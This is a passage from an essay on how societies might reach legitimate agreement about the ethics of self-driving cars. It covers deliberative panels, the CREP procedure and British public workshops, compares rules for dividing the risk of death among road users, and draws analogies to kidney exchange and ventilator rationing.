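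If a self-driving car followed the average weights from a website's voters and killed a woman's husband, she would have trouble finding anyone to ask why, because she can't hold the website's visitors to account as she can a legislature. The manufacturer could blame the voters, and no voter could recognise the decision as their own. Legislators who adopted the weights would need a justification they could explain, and they couldn't provide one just by reporting that the average weight on passengers was −4.

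The lack of a way to revise the result is perhaps the easiest of these problems to fix, since engineers can update the software. Noothigattu and colleagues want to add ethical and legal principles over time and use the combined opinion only for cases those principles leave open. But the system has no procedure for road users to demand an update, and asking people the same questions again would record different answers only if something had given them a reason to change their minds.

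## Reaching agreement through deliberation

Deliberation is a way to give people such reasons through structured discussion, in which they learn the facts, hear other views and may revise their own. Because deliberation can change people's opinions, its results need a different kind of checking from those of a poll, which only records the opinions people already have.

### What discussion adds to a poll

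In the town of 100 residents, a majority first favored the close pass. After a weekend of discussion, residents broadly supported the wide pass, partly because they had learned how much danger the close pass posed to the cyclist.

Hearing one another's reasons can matter just as much. One resident may vote for the close pass to save half a minute and another because she is afraid of the lorry, but a poll counts their votes the same. If they meet and the second resident explains her fear, somebody can point out that staying behind would protect her just as well. She may not mind waiting, which her vote alone could not show.

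Farmer, in *The compromise of the machines*, an article for Britain's Fabian Society, recommends a citizens' assembly on machine ethics, where ordinary people would learn about the question and work out a joint answer. He expects agreement to become easier, because some moral differences come from emotional reactions that matter less once somebody points them out. He also thinks machine ethics is unusually hard for liberal democracies, because people with different values can normally support the same policy for different reasons, but programming a car means choosing its moral principles. That may be true of a general theory for dilemma cases, but a utilitarian and a Kantian can both vote for a rule that cars leave 1.5 metres of clearance. An assembly would probably do better to discuss rules of that kind than to look for a moral framework.

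A change of opinion doesn't by itself show that deliberation worked. The town's residents might have changed their minds because the cyclists spoke well, because the organiser's slides were one-sided, or because nobody wanted to look selfish in front of the neighbours. Stronger evidence would be residents correctly stating the facts afterwards and explaining which facts had persuaded them. A private vote at the end would reduce the pressure to conform. The organisers could also run the meeting twice, with different residents and presenters. If one group settled on the wide pass and the other on the close pass, the result probably depended on who took part.

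Full agreement isn't necessary. A meeting that ends 60 to 40 has still achieved something if the two sides now agree on how many people get hurt and disagree only about what half a minute is worth.

### How CREP works

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, set out a procedure that combines surveys, discussion and moral philosophy. It adapts Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts judgements and principles until they fit together. CREP starts from the judgements of a whole public, and its goal is a policy rather than a moral theory. It has five steps:

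1. **Gather** the public's preferences, through large surveys and, where feasible, citizens' juries.
2. **Screen** them for bias, misunderstanding and the effects of wording.
3. **Test** the remaining preferences against several ethical theories.
4. **Deliberate** about what policy the preferences and theories support together.
5. **Pass** the policy to the democratic process.

In the second step, researchers discard answers that depend on the order or wording of the questions, or on a passing mood. They check that respondents understood the choice, had time to think and resemble the population as a whole. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues mention research, some of it using virtual reality, which suggests that people are more willing to sacrifice some to save a greater number than their answers to hypothetical dilemmas indicate.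 Researchers could correct a large survey for such a gap. The town's 55 votes for the close pass would fail this step, because the residents didn't know how much danger they were choosing for the cyclist.

The third step uses several theories because no single theory has general support. The more theories a preference fits, the closer it comes to an overlapping consensus and the stronger the case for making it policy. If a preference conflicts with all or most reasonable theories, policymakers should drop it, however popular it is.

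### Three preferences put through the procedure

Savulescu and colleagues apply CREP to preferences from the Moral Machine, using three moral theories. Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the most wellbeing. Contractualism, in their simplified version of Rawls, favours the rule people would choose if they didn't know which person in the case they would be. Kantianism holds that human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others.

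| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | For | For | Against, on a strict reading | A strong claim to shape policy |
| The young over the old | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Against | Unsettled |
| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Rejected, however popular |

If a car can save either five people or one, somebody who might turn out to be any of the six has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if it saves the larger group, but only a 1 in 2 chance if it tosses a coin. Contractualists therefore agree with utilitarians that the car should save the five. A strict Kantian might toss the coin anyway, because it gives everyone an equal chance, but hardly anyone else would. In an earlier study of emergency choices, only 2 of 109 people tossed a coin to decide between saving one life and saving five.

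Support for saving the larger group leaves open whether the car may steer into a bystander to do it. Germany's ethics commission took the Kantian idea to mean that a car may not change course to sacrifice people who weren't involved.

None of the theories supports sparing women over men. A person's sex doesn't reliably affect how much wellbeing their life will contain, and someone who didn't know whether they would be a man or a woman would want both to have an equal chance of being spared. Kantians rule out all such distinctions between people.

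Age is the difficult factor. Utilitarians favour the young because they have more life ahead of them, and contractualists would probably agree, but Kantians would not. The study of emergency choices complicates the contractualist answer. Participants choosing between two infants with very different life expectancies saved the one who would live longer, but when the gap was small, such as 40 years against 41, they tended to prefer a coin toss. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old, though they leave the matter to further deliberation and research.

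They also admit they have no "ready recipe" for a fairly widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. A policy based on such a preference, they write, may be legitimate but has "only qualified moral justification". Unfortunately, legislators most need help with these cases, since they don't need a five-step procedure to know that cars shouldn't favour women.

### Who screens and who chooses the theories

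The Moral Machine data show that screening is harder than it looks. Savulescu and colleagues accepted the data as a fairly robust record of public opinion, partly because the sample was large and demographic groups agreed, although the forced choice had shaped many of the answers. Accepting those answers did no harm when the choice was between women and men, because the theories rejected that preference anyway, but it matters for age. In Bigman and Gray's surveys, most of the support for sparing the young disappeared once people could choose to treat young and old equally, so whoever does the screening decides whether there is a widespread preference to test.

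Some screening decisions are moral decisions. In research by one of the paper's three authors, respondents always put non-disabled people ahead of disabled people, even when the disability was mild. The second step should remove this preference if it is prejudice, but if it is a judgement about how well people's lives go, it should be kept and tested against the theories in the third step. To tell which it is, the screener has to decide whether disability makes a life worse before the theories are applied. Savulescu and colleagues point to survey evidence that disabled people are often highly satisfied with their lives.

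The choice of theories raises a similar problem. Savulescu and colleagues consider using the principles most common among the public, which would help legitimacy, but they prefer theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. They want some balance between the two, so that the result is neither remote from public thinking nor open to popular prejudice. Two of their three theories favour sparing the young. Adding strict egalitarianism and a religious ethic that treats every life as equally sacred would put three of the five against it. The two theories in favour are also not fully independent, since Savulescu and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people who don't know which position they will occupy often choose much as a utilitarian would.

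One suggestion is that when moral theories conflict, policymakers could give more weight to those that better reflect the public's views. This risks counting the same opinions twice. If most people want to spare the young, utilitarianism gains weight because it supports the same choice, and that added weight then strengthens the case for sparing the young.

### Does opinion ever change the theory?

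Hölzer reports that in the version of CREP in Paulo and Kirchmair's book, a policy has more support the more it reflects public preferences and the more it coheres with moral theories. He objects that they hardly explain how to balance the two, so their approach "risks appearing additive rather than integrative". In ordinary reflective equilibrium, someone can revise a theory because of a firm judgement about a case, or give up a judgement because of a good theory, whereas the book's version is closer to assessing a policy against opinion and theory separately.

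The objection is a good one. Suppose one policy has 80% public support and fits one moral theory, while another has 55% and fits three. We can't add up the support for each policy and compare the totals until somebody decides how many percentage points a theory should count for.

To some extent the charge also applies to CREP. Savulescu and colleagues deliberately leave the moral theories unchanged, because they want a policy and don't expect to settle the disagreements of moral philosophy first, which is sensible for a regulator with a deadline. But their treatment of age goes further than their description of the method. The finding about coin tosses led them to suggest that contractualism might count large differences in age and ignore small ones, so evidence about people's judgements did change what they took a theory to imply. Conversely, a panel of citizens could give up a preference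 after hearing what follows from it.

Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker where the theories conflict, as they do on age. They argue that this favours ignoring age, since most jurisdictions ban age discrimination. Hölzer doubts that this adds a new moral reason, because Kantians already reject distinctions based on age. He also notes that the tie-breaker can exclude a policy without selecting one. Clearances of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 metres might all respect human rights, so a council would still have to choose between them.

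He would also exclude studies whose scenarios ignore the limits of a vehicle's sensors, which would rule out much of the Moral Machine before he applied any theory.

### Do experts keep the last word?

A fairly small group makes the decision in the fourth step. Savulescu and colleagues call this unavoidable for technically complex policy. The group may include ethicists, lawyers and scientists, as well as lay people, members of marginalised groups and those the policy affects most. Its members are supposed to look for coherence between the public's intuitions and its principles, and to set aside their own preferences.

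A parliament can legally reject what these experts propose, but the experts control much of what it sees. If they discard a preference as biased, legislators may never hear of it, and an expert who dislikes a popular view would be tempted to find a bias behind it. Publishing every discarded preference with the reason would help. So would returning the draft policy to the citizens' juries, because in CREP the public's discussion comes before the experts' and the public has no scheduled chance to say that the experts misunderstood it.

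### Britain's 2026 workshops

The British government has tried deliberation on a different question. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and ministers must publish principles for judging whether the vehicles meet that standard. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), written by the consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility, describes six workshops on what the public makes of the standard.

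The researchers chose a large city (Leicester), a small one (Stirling) and a rural area (Acle, in Norfolk), and held separate workshops for drivers and non-drivers in each. Each drivers' workshop had 15 people. The non-drivers' workshops had 14 in Leicester, 14 in Stirling and 11 in Acle, which brought the total across all six workshops to 84. Rural non-drivers were hard to recruit, partly because the journey to the venue in Norwich put them off.

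Participants watched a video about self-driving vehicles and questioned an expert. They discussed figures for deaths and serious injuries on the road, sorted cards describing traffic situations, and considered which evidence of safety they would trust. They also saw a graph that ran from dangerous driving up to the standard of careful and competent driving, with the average driver placed below that standard. Before and after these activities, they answered surveys on whether the standard was a reasonable benchmark for self-driving vehicles.

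| Answer | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Support nearly doubled, and most of the change seems to have come from people who had been unsure. Some participants could say what had changed their minds. One rural non-driver had thought most drivers were careful and competent, but reconsidered after seeing the casualty figures and thinking about how often crashes happened on a nearby main road. Mostly, though, the figures reinforced what people already believed. Participants who thought well of human drivers found them proportionate to the amount of driving, while others found them high.

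The graph is a bigger problem for anyone citing the 72.6%. The researchers acknowledge that it may have raised support above what the phrase alone would have received. People accepted the standard only once they understood it as clearly better than average driving. Learning what a phrase means is a good reason to change one's mind, but here the meaning came from the graph, and the report itself says that the standard lacks a clear definition. If a regulator later applied the phrase more leniently, it would be using a standard these participants had not agreed to. Showing the graph in only half the workshops would have revealed how much of the increase it caused.

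The participants found "careful and competent" vague and wanted it accompanied by concrete descriptions of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and being considerate. They wanted the government to set the standard and an independent body to check it. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety records. Nobody wanted companies to set the standards or assess themselves. Participants also expected monitoring to continue after the vehicles were on the road.

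Drivers and non-drivers disagreed about the motorists whom self-driving vehicles are supposed to match. Most drivers thought that the majority of British motorists were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. This difference matters for a standard based on human driving, and a single poll of the public would have obscured it.

The published research questions and session plan contain nothing about dilemma cases, or about how a car should divide risk between its passengers and other people. Participants came close to the subject unprompted. Non-drivers in Stirling raised the problem of vehicles driving too close to cyclists, and drivers in Norfolk didn't want self-driving vehicles to be so cautious that they frustrated everyone else. These are the two sides of the overtaking example, but the researchers recorded them as separate items on lists of good behaviour.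 Drivers in Leicester listed managing "moral decisions" among the things the vehicles must do.

Participants also couldn't reject the standard, since it was already law. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) says the findings will inform the statement of safety principles. The research was also meant to advise the government on communication, and the report suggests finding out which examples of good driving are "most persuasive". A ministry can reasonably want to know this, but the knowledge serves social acceptance more than legitimacy.

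### Earlier debates

In the best-known earlier exercise, which was much larger, the French consultancy Missions Publiques brought together 361 people in five places on 27 January 2018. Mathieu, Ferrando and colleagues (2019), in *Moving on #2*, report that 70% of them knew little or nothing about driverless vehicles. The organisers sent everyone a magazine beforehand and showed a video before each session. Participants could vote for several options and against the ones they disliked, which reveals more about their views than a single choice does. But they faced nearly 50 questions, on subjects from personal data to flying taxis, between 9 am and about 5:30 pm, which left roughly ten minutes for each question even with no break for lunch.

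The debates then spread abroad, and the 2019 round included seventeen territories in nine countries, according to Missions Publiques' *International Citizens’ Dialogue on Driverless Mobility*. In *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility*, Chng, Kong and colleagues (2021) analysed dialogues with 945 people in 15 cities in North America, Europe and Asia. They found optimism in every city, a preference for using the technology in public transport, and more trust in national governments than in anyone else to lead its introduction.

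This last finding fits the British one, and it is more convincing because separate groups in very different countries reached it. But it has a similar weakness. Participants trusted vehicles less as the level of automation rose, and Chng and colleagues suspect this was partly because of how automation was presented. Describing it as a ladder of levels may make each step seem more difficult and dangerous than the last. The organisers' explanation may therefore have lowered trust in these debates, much as the British graph may have raised support.

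The citizens had little control over the agenda. CSPO's *Our Driverless Futures*, on the American forums, explains that workshops of experts and stakeholders developed the themes and questions. The partners in the French debate included the aircraft maker Airbus, the insurer Allianz and the transport operator Keolis. A company that might run driverless buses has an interest in whether people discuss how to introduce them or whether to have them at all, though this doesn't show that the questions favoured the partners. Wiatrak and Mathieu (2019) list participants' call to "go beyond one day of dialogue" among the results from Lille.

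In a small British project reported in *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) did ask participants who should bear the danger. They held two workshops of about three hours in London, attended by 15 people. Nine others had accepted but didn't come. Participants imagined standing on a crowded self-driving bus and losing their balance when it braked hard for an elderly person in the road. Some would accept injuries on the bus to protect the pedestrian, who was likely to be hurt worse, while others wanted everybody to be valued equally.

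The discussion didn't always lead to sound judgements. When the researchers replaced the pedestrian with a dog and put a moped too close behind the bus, one participant said they would rather endanger the moped's rider, who was breaking the rules, than the dog. That view conflicts with every theory in CREP. A single workshop doesn't check views against moral theories, and three hours may not be long enough for other participants to argue someone out of such a view.

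Reed and colleagues list equal protection for all road users among the "ethical red lines" that seemed to have broad support, but the evidence for this is thin. Workshop participants disagreed about how to weigh passengers against pedestrians, and the project's survey, which had 1,502 usable responses, did not show clear support for equal protection either. When asked whether a bus should put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, respondents averaged 5.23 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the midpoint was the most common answer. Some respondents may have chosen it because they favoured equality, and others because they did not know.

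One survey question resembled the overtaking example. Respondents largely agreed, with an average of 7.68, that the bus should not cross double white lines to overtake a cyclist doing 14 miles an hour, even if waiting held up traffic. This result favors the cyclist, but the question was about breaking a traffic rule and didn't mention her safety.

Two of the researchers, Nick Reed and Ed Houghton, also worked on the 2026 workshops. They evidently knew how to ask the public about dividing risk, so the later project's narrower scope probably reflects what the department wanted to know.

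### Do people outside the room have to accept the result?

Farmer's second argument for a citizens' assembly is that a conclusion reached through discussion belongs to "everyone involved", including those who disagreed at first. The participants may well feel this way, but in a large country nearly everyone would not take part, and the argument gives them no reason to accept the assembly's conclusion.

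Defenders of small panels can answer that a panel shows what the rest of the public would think if they had the time and the facts. Suppose a city of 100,000 chooses 100 residents by lot, and 80 of them support the wide pass after a weekend of deliberation. If the selection was random, between 72% and 88% of the whole city would probably support it after the same weekend. That result is a better guide to informed opinion than a poll of people who have never thought about clearance.

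The estimate depends on who takes part. None of the British workshops used a random sample, and the 2026 researchers say their sample was not representative. Small panels can also miss the people with the most at stake. If 2% of a population cycles every day, a random panel of 15 has a 74% chance of including no daily cyclist, and even a panel of 84 has an 18% chance. Organisers can reserve places for cyclists, but then they have to decide how many, which raises the problem of weighting votes again.

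Even a perfect estimate wouldn't be consent. If a forecast of how people would vote could bind them, a government with good enough pollsters could legitimately cancel elections. The panel's members also hold no office, so they are no more answerable to the cyclist than poll respondents are.

A jury can send a person to prison because a law gives it that power, not because its twelve members agree. A judge supervises the trial, and the defendant can appeal. A parliament could similarly give a citizens' panel the power to set clearances, within limits and subject to review by a court. The panel's authority would then come from the law that set it up, and its members' agreement would only be the way it used that authority.

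Savulescu and colleagues accept something close to this when they submit their policy to the democratic process as a final step. They point out that a law can be legitimate without public support if the public had a part in making it, for example by electing the legislators. Reed and colleagues likewise want affected communities to help shape how self-driving vehicles behave. They also want a government agency to oversee the process, so that people who dislike the result can express this when they vote.

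A panel without legal powers can still make it harder for a council to ignore the public. The council could be required to reply in writing to each recommendation and to publish the reasons of the 20 members who disagreed as well as those of the 80 who agreed. If the council then adopted the wide pass, the cyclist would have to obey a rule made by the council rather than by 100 strangers, and she could use the minority's arguments to campaign against it.

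## Agreeing on who should bear a risk of death

A council that can agree on how much room cars should leave cyclists may still fail to agree on dilemma cases. Nearly everyone would tell the car to do as little harm as possible, but several rules fit that instruction, and they can send the same car in different directions.

Suppose a self-driving car passes a parked van, and two pedestrians are in the road ahead, too close for it to stop. While braking as hard as possible, the car can continue towards them, swerve onto a separate cycle path where a woman is riding, or steer into a concrete barrier. The figures are invented, and each manoeuvre endangers only the people listed beside it.

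| Manoeuvre | Who is at risk | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course | Two pedestrians | 40% | 0.8 |
| Swerve | One cyclist | 60% | 0.6 |
| Hit the barrier | The passenger | 50% | 0.5 |

The expected number of deaths is the sum of each person's risk of dying. If this situation occurred 100 times and the car always kept its course, about 80 pedestrians would die. Philosophers have defended at least four rules for such a choice.

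| Rule | What it requires | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | Choose the lowest total risk | The barrier |
| Worst-placed person | Make the highest risk to any one person as low as possible | Keeping course |
| Equal chances | Give everyone the same chance of survival, whatever the numbers | A weighted lottery |
| No diversion | Don't move danger onto somebody uninvolved | Not the cycle path |

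The argument for minimizing expected deaths appeals to self-interest. Someone who knew they would be one of these four people, but not which one, would face a 20% risk of death if the car kept its course, 15% if it swerved and 12.5% if it hit the barrier. Gogoll and Müller defended their mandatory setting in much the same way.

### Protecting the worst-placed person

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, also asks what self-interested people would agree to if they didn't know who they would be, but reaches a different answer. His software estimates each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre, then selects the manoeuvre with the highest minimum probability. Here the minimums are 60%, 40% and 50%, so the car keeps its course, which gives everyone at least a 60% chance of surviving.

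The two answers differ because the people choosing are given different information. Savulescu and colleagues' simplified contractualist knew how many people were in each group and could work out the odds. Rawls withheld that information from his choosers. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben argues that withholding it makes people take every position seriously, since nobody can dismiss the worst one as unlikely. If the odds are unknown, it is prudent to make the worst outcome as good as possible.

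This rule can lead to many more deaths. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a case in which four pedestrians would each have a 5% chance of surviving a collision, and the passenger would have a 1% chance of surviving a crash into a wall. The rule protects the passenger, so the car hits the pedestrians, which would kill nearly four people on average instead of one. If the two survival figures were swapped, the car would hit the wall. The choice therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points, which is far smaller than any error a car is likely to make when estimating survival chances in an emergency.

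The rule also rewards people for being more vulnerable in a crash. A passenger without a seat belt is less likely to survive hitting the wall, so the car is more likely to avoid it. Philosophical Disquisitions argues that this incentive is probably overstated, because dilemma cases are rare and a seat belt helps in every other crash.

Keeling, in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects Leben's rule. He draws on a standard principle of rational choice, roughly that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth accepting for the sake of a better one. People act on this principle whenever they cross a road to buy a newspaper, whereas someone who considered only the worst outcome would stay at home. Leben's rule has the same fault of considering only the worst outcome. If a car must choose between exposing one person to a 50% risk of death and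 exposing ten people to a 49% risk each, the rule favours the second option because the highest individual risk is one percentage point lower, even though the expected number of deaths is 4.9 instead of 0.5.

Keeling also points out that the rule would save the larger group if the car knew exactly who would die. Every manoeuvre would then have a death as its worst outcome, so the rule would compare the remaining people. Uncertainty alone can therefore turn the car towards the larger group, which is hard to justify to the people in that group.

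Leben changed how the rule handles ties. His original version would have tossed a coin to decide whether to save one person or five when all of them faced the same risk, but the version in his book saves the five. He changed it because the original could treat two outcomes as equally good even when one was better for somebody and worse for nobody.

### What equal chances would require

John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers shouldn't decide whom to save. When five people die, each loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as large. He would therefore toss a coin between saving one stranger and saving five, giving all six an even chance. In *Should the probabilities count?*, Rasmussen (2012) extends the debate to cases that differ in more than the number of people. Self-driving cars would have to handle such cases, since their possible manoeuvres are rarely equally dangerous.

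In the example, choosing among the three manoeuvres with equal probability would not give equal chances. The cyclist's risk of death would be 20%, the passenger's about 17% and each pedestrian's about 13%. To equalise them, the car would have to choose the less deadly manoeuvres more often. A draw with 37 tickets does this exactly:

| Manoeuvre | Tickets | Risk to each person concerned |
|---|---|---|
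| Keep course | 15 | 15/37 × 40% = 16.2% |
| Swerve | 10 | 10/37 × 60% = 16.2% |
| Hit the barrier | 12 | 12/37 × 50% = 16.2% |

All four people now have the same risk, but the expected deaths rise from 0.5 with the barrier to about 0.65. Over 100 such cases, equalizing the risk would lead to around 15 more deaths.

The lottery has an advantage that Leben's rule does not account for. Before the draw, nobody's risk is above 16.2%, whereas keeping course exposes two people to a risk of 40%. People who care most about the worst-placed person therefore have a reason to prefer the lottery if they measure risk before the draw. After the draw, somebody always faces a risk of at least 40%, so people who agree to protect the worst-placed person would still have to agree on when to measure risk.

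Most people would probably reject the lottery anyway, since even those who want impartiality tend to prefer a car that stays on course. A lottery would also be hard to explain to the cyclist's family, who would learn that the car could have hit a barrier but hit her because it drew one of her ten tickets.

### Involved and uninvolved people

The rules so far compare the size of each risk and ignore how a person comes to face it. Such rules could justify a scheme that John Harris, who later criticized the Moral Machine, imagined in 1975. In it, a society chooses a healthy person by lot, kills them and uses their organs to save two or more patients. Fewer people die overall, so anyone who might be either a patient or a donor seems to have a reason to agree, but most people find the scheme appalling.

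Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem, thought the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. On her view, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, but may give a scarce drug to five people who each need a little instead of one who needs it all. Applied to cars, this suggests that a vehicle may not drive into a café to save its passengers, even if there are more people in the car than in the café, because the customers would not be involved in the accident unless the car turned towards them.

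It is less clear who on the road counts as uninvolved. On a causal account, it is anyone who would be safe if the car kept its course. On an account based on claims, it depends on what people have agreed to, been warned about or gained from. Judith Jarvis Thomson illustrated this in 1976 with five railway workers, who know the danger and get extra pay for it, and a picnicker on another track. The mayor has invited the picnicker to lunch there and promised that it is safe. If the mayor has to decide where a runaway trolley goes, the picnicker has the stronger claim against him.

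| Person | Causal account | Claims account |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in the road | Involved | Involved |
| Cyclist on a separate path | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
| Passenger | Uninvolved | Involved |

Both accounts protect the cyclist, but they differ on the passenger. The passenger would be unhurt if the car kept its course, so the causal account also forbids steering into the barrier, and the car hits the pedestrians. But the passenger has also chosen to ride in the car and benefits from the trip, so the claims account leaves both the barrier and keeping course open, and another rule is needed to choose between them.

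If the cyclist were in the next traffic lane, the causal account would still protect her. The claims account might not, because she would have joined the traffic and could be expected to know its dangers. That seems a weak reason if the road is her only way to work.

A strict ban on diverting harm faces another difficulty. Foot distinguished the surgeon from the driver of a runaway trolley, who will kill somebody whichever track he takes and should therefore kill fewer. A company whose car is heading for two pedestrians looks more like the driver, because the danger to them comes from the car itself and not from an illness. They too have a claim not to be hit, and a car that keeps its course does more than fail to rescue them.

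The ban is more persuasive as a rule about places. A car that never leaves the carriageway for a pavement, café terrace or cycle path gives people somewhere to be safe, and other road users can predict what it will do. The rule doesn't require software to judge what anyone has consented to. A council could also explain it in one sentence, which would be difficult with the other three rules.

### How medicine has looked for agreement

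People also disagree about whom hospitals should save when they cannot save everyone. The Moral Machine team observes in Behavioral Scientist that some would give scarce equipment to whoever comes first, others to the patients with the best chance of recovery or the longest life ahead, and others to people with important roles, such as transplant surgeons.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to build public views into a kind of life-and-death software that is already in use. In a kidney exchange, patients who have willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another, and an algorithm looks for the best set of swaps. Often several sets produce the same number of transplants, and the standard software chooses among them arbitrarily.

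The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which features of a patient ought to count and which ought not. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, followed by behaviour that affects health (53 and 5) and general health (44 and 9). Only 18 people said that having dependants should count. The survey had given age as an example, which probably led more people to mention it.

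Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get a kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
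| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77% |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 44% |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36% |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 6% |

Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into weights but used them only to break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the weights to choose among the ways of reaching that number. The researchers thought it would be wrong to let the weights reduce the number of transplants, because nobody had asked the respondents to choose between, say, two patients of one type and three of another.

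In simulations covering five years, both the standard and the adapted software found matches for about 62% of the pairs. But the adapted version matched patients of the most favoured type nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured. Nearly all the difference was among pairs with blood types that are hard to match. The size of the weights hardly mattered, since evenly spaced weights in the same order gave almost identical results.

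That last result is encouraging because people may be able to agree on an order of priority without agreeing on how much more one patient matters than another. But the survey, like the Moral Machine, made everyone choose, so it can't show how many respondents would have preferred to treat patients equally. Heavy drinking also counted against patients more than cancer did, and some respondents may have been assigning blame rather than judging who would benefit. Freedman and colleagues present the system as a demonstration and don't recommend using the weights. They say a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons, and give the decision-makers the medical facts.

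Researchers held public forums across Maryland where people discussed who should get a ventilator in a severe flu pandemic, instead of making pairwise choices. The results were intended to inform the state's plan for a ventilator shortage. Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 30 people in Central Texas in 2018 (*Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, 2020).

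Participants read about the problem beforehand and heard an expert presentation. In groups of four to seven, they considered six principles for allocating ventilators: the best chance of surviving the illness, the longest life afterwards, the fewest stages of life already lived, value to others in the pandemic, first come first served, and a lottery. They questioned clinicians, ethicists and disaster experts. They then discussed whether staff may ever take one patient off a ventilator to save another, when both would die without it. Health professionals met separately so that their views wouldn't sway the other participants.

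Residents of both states cared most about fairness. The Texans wanted an even distribution of ventilators and clear criteria applied consistently, and they brought up obligations to family more readily than the Marylanders did. Views on scarcity also varied within Maryland, with local history and place. But agreement on fairness gives a planner little guidance, since someone could defend almost any of the six principles as fair. The Texas group was also small, mostly urban and highly educated, and Schoch-Spana and colleagues treat its findings as suggestive.

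Such engagement was fairly common in American planning. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 state plans for rationing care in a disaster and found that 21 included continuing engagement with communities and health workers. Eighteen had a strong ethical grounding, and 16 clearly set out what would trigger rationing and who would be responsible. *Including the public in pandemic planning* found an earlier set of forums useful for anticipating local problems but warned that small groups may not represent the public. Medicine therefore offers good examples of how to consult people about life-and-death choices, but much less evidence that consultation produces agreement.

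### Where patients and road users differ

When a patient who doesn't get a kidney dies of kidney disease, the hospital has only failed to save them, whereas a cyclist hit by a swerving car would have got home safely if the car had gone elsewhere. Patients compete for kidneys they have no prior right to, but road users have a claim not to be hit. The medical counterpart of swerving into the cyclist would be Harris's organ lottery, in which healthy people are chosen at random and killed for their organs, and no hospital would consider it.

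For that reason, the kidney study's rule of maximising transplants doesn't show that cars should minimise deaths. People can fully support that rule and still object to a car that leaves the road to hit one person instead of two. Patients also join a kidney exchange voluntarily, and their doctors know their ages and medical histories. The cyclist hasn't agreed to take part in anything similar, and the car can detect little about her beyond her size, position and speed.

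Moving a ventilator from one patient to another comes closer, because it takes away something that is keeping a person alive, but the illness is still the threat to that patient. A better comparison may be research in which scientists deliberately infect volunteers, since a volunteer might infect somebody who never agreed to take part. That bystander is in much the same position as the cyclist. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* cites work by Shah, Miller and Lynch on a proposed Zika study. They recommend consulting the community about local behaviour, risks and concerns.

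The comparison also changes what the public would be asked. Researchers would discuss with the neighbours whether to run the study at all and how to keep the virus from spreading, not which of them should catch Zika if something went wrong. The equivalent for cars is to ask residents where and how fast the vehicles may drive, before any dilemma arises.

### Agreeing in stages

People who can't agree on a complete rule may be able to agree on parts of it. The most promising order is to rule out decisions based on personal traits, then look for agreement on how the number of people at risk and their involvement should count, and finally set a default for whatever remains unsettled.

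Gender and social status should be the easiest traits to exclude. Support for using them mostly disappeared once surveys offered equal treatment as an option, none of CREP's theories favoured sparing women, and Germany already forbids using them. Age is more contested, but the sensor limits Hölzer describes are a practical reason to exclude it too. A utilitarian who would spare the young in principle can accept a rule that ignores age, because a car that often guesses ages wrong won't save many years of life. A Kantian can accept the same rule because it respects people's equal dignity.

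That agreement could end if the technology improves. Philosophical Disquisitions mentions that people could carry devices that transmit their expected years of healthy life to cars, although the surveillance would have serious drawbacks. A utilitarian might accept such a system, though a Kantian would still object. A city that wants the exclusion to last should therefore adopt it as a rule rather than rely on the limits of today's sensors.

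Traits excluded from the rule can also affect the car's choices through its risk estimates. An old person is less likely to survive a given impact than a young adult, so an accurate estimate of expected deaths would use age. The car might then steer away from an 80-year-old and towards a 25-year-old, or towards a cyclist with a helmet instead of one without. To prevent this, the agreement has to require the software to assume the same physical resilience for everyone in a similar position, which makes its estimates somewhat less accurate. The Munich planner already works roughly this way.

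It is harder to agree on how much weight to give the number of people at risk and their involvement in the traffic. Surveys find steady support for saving more lives, but they have seldom asked about people who are clearly outside the traffic. In the Moral Machine's drawings, the possible victims were in the car or in the road. A useful survey would give some respondents the case with the cyclist on her own path and others the same case with her in the next lane, then increase the number of pedestrians. Many people who would refuse to endanger one cyclist to save two pedestrians might agree to do it to save twenty.

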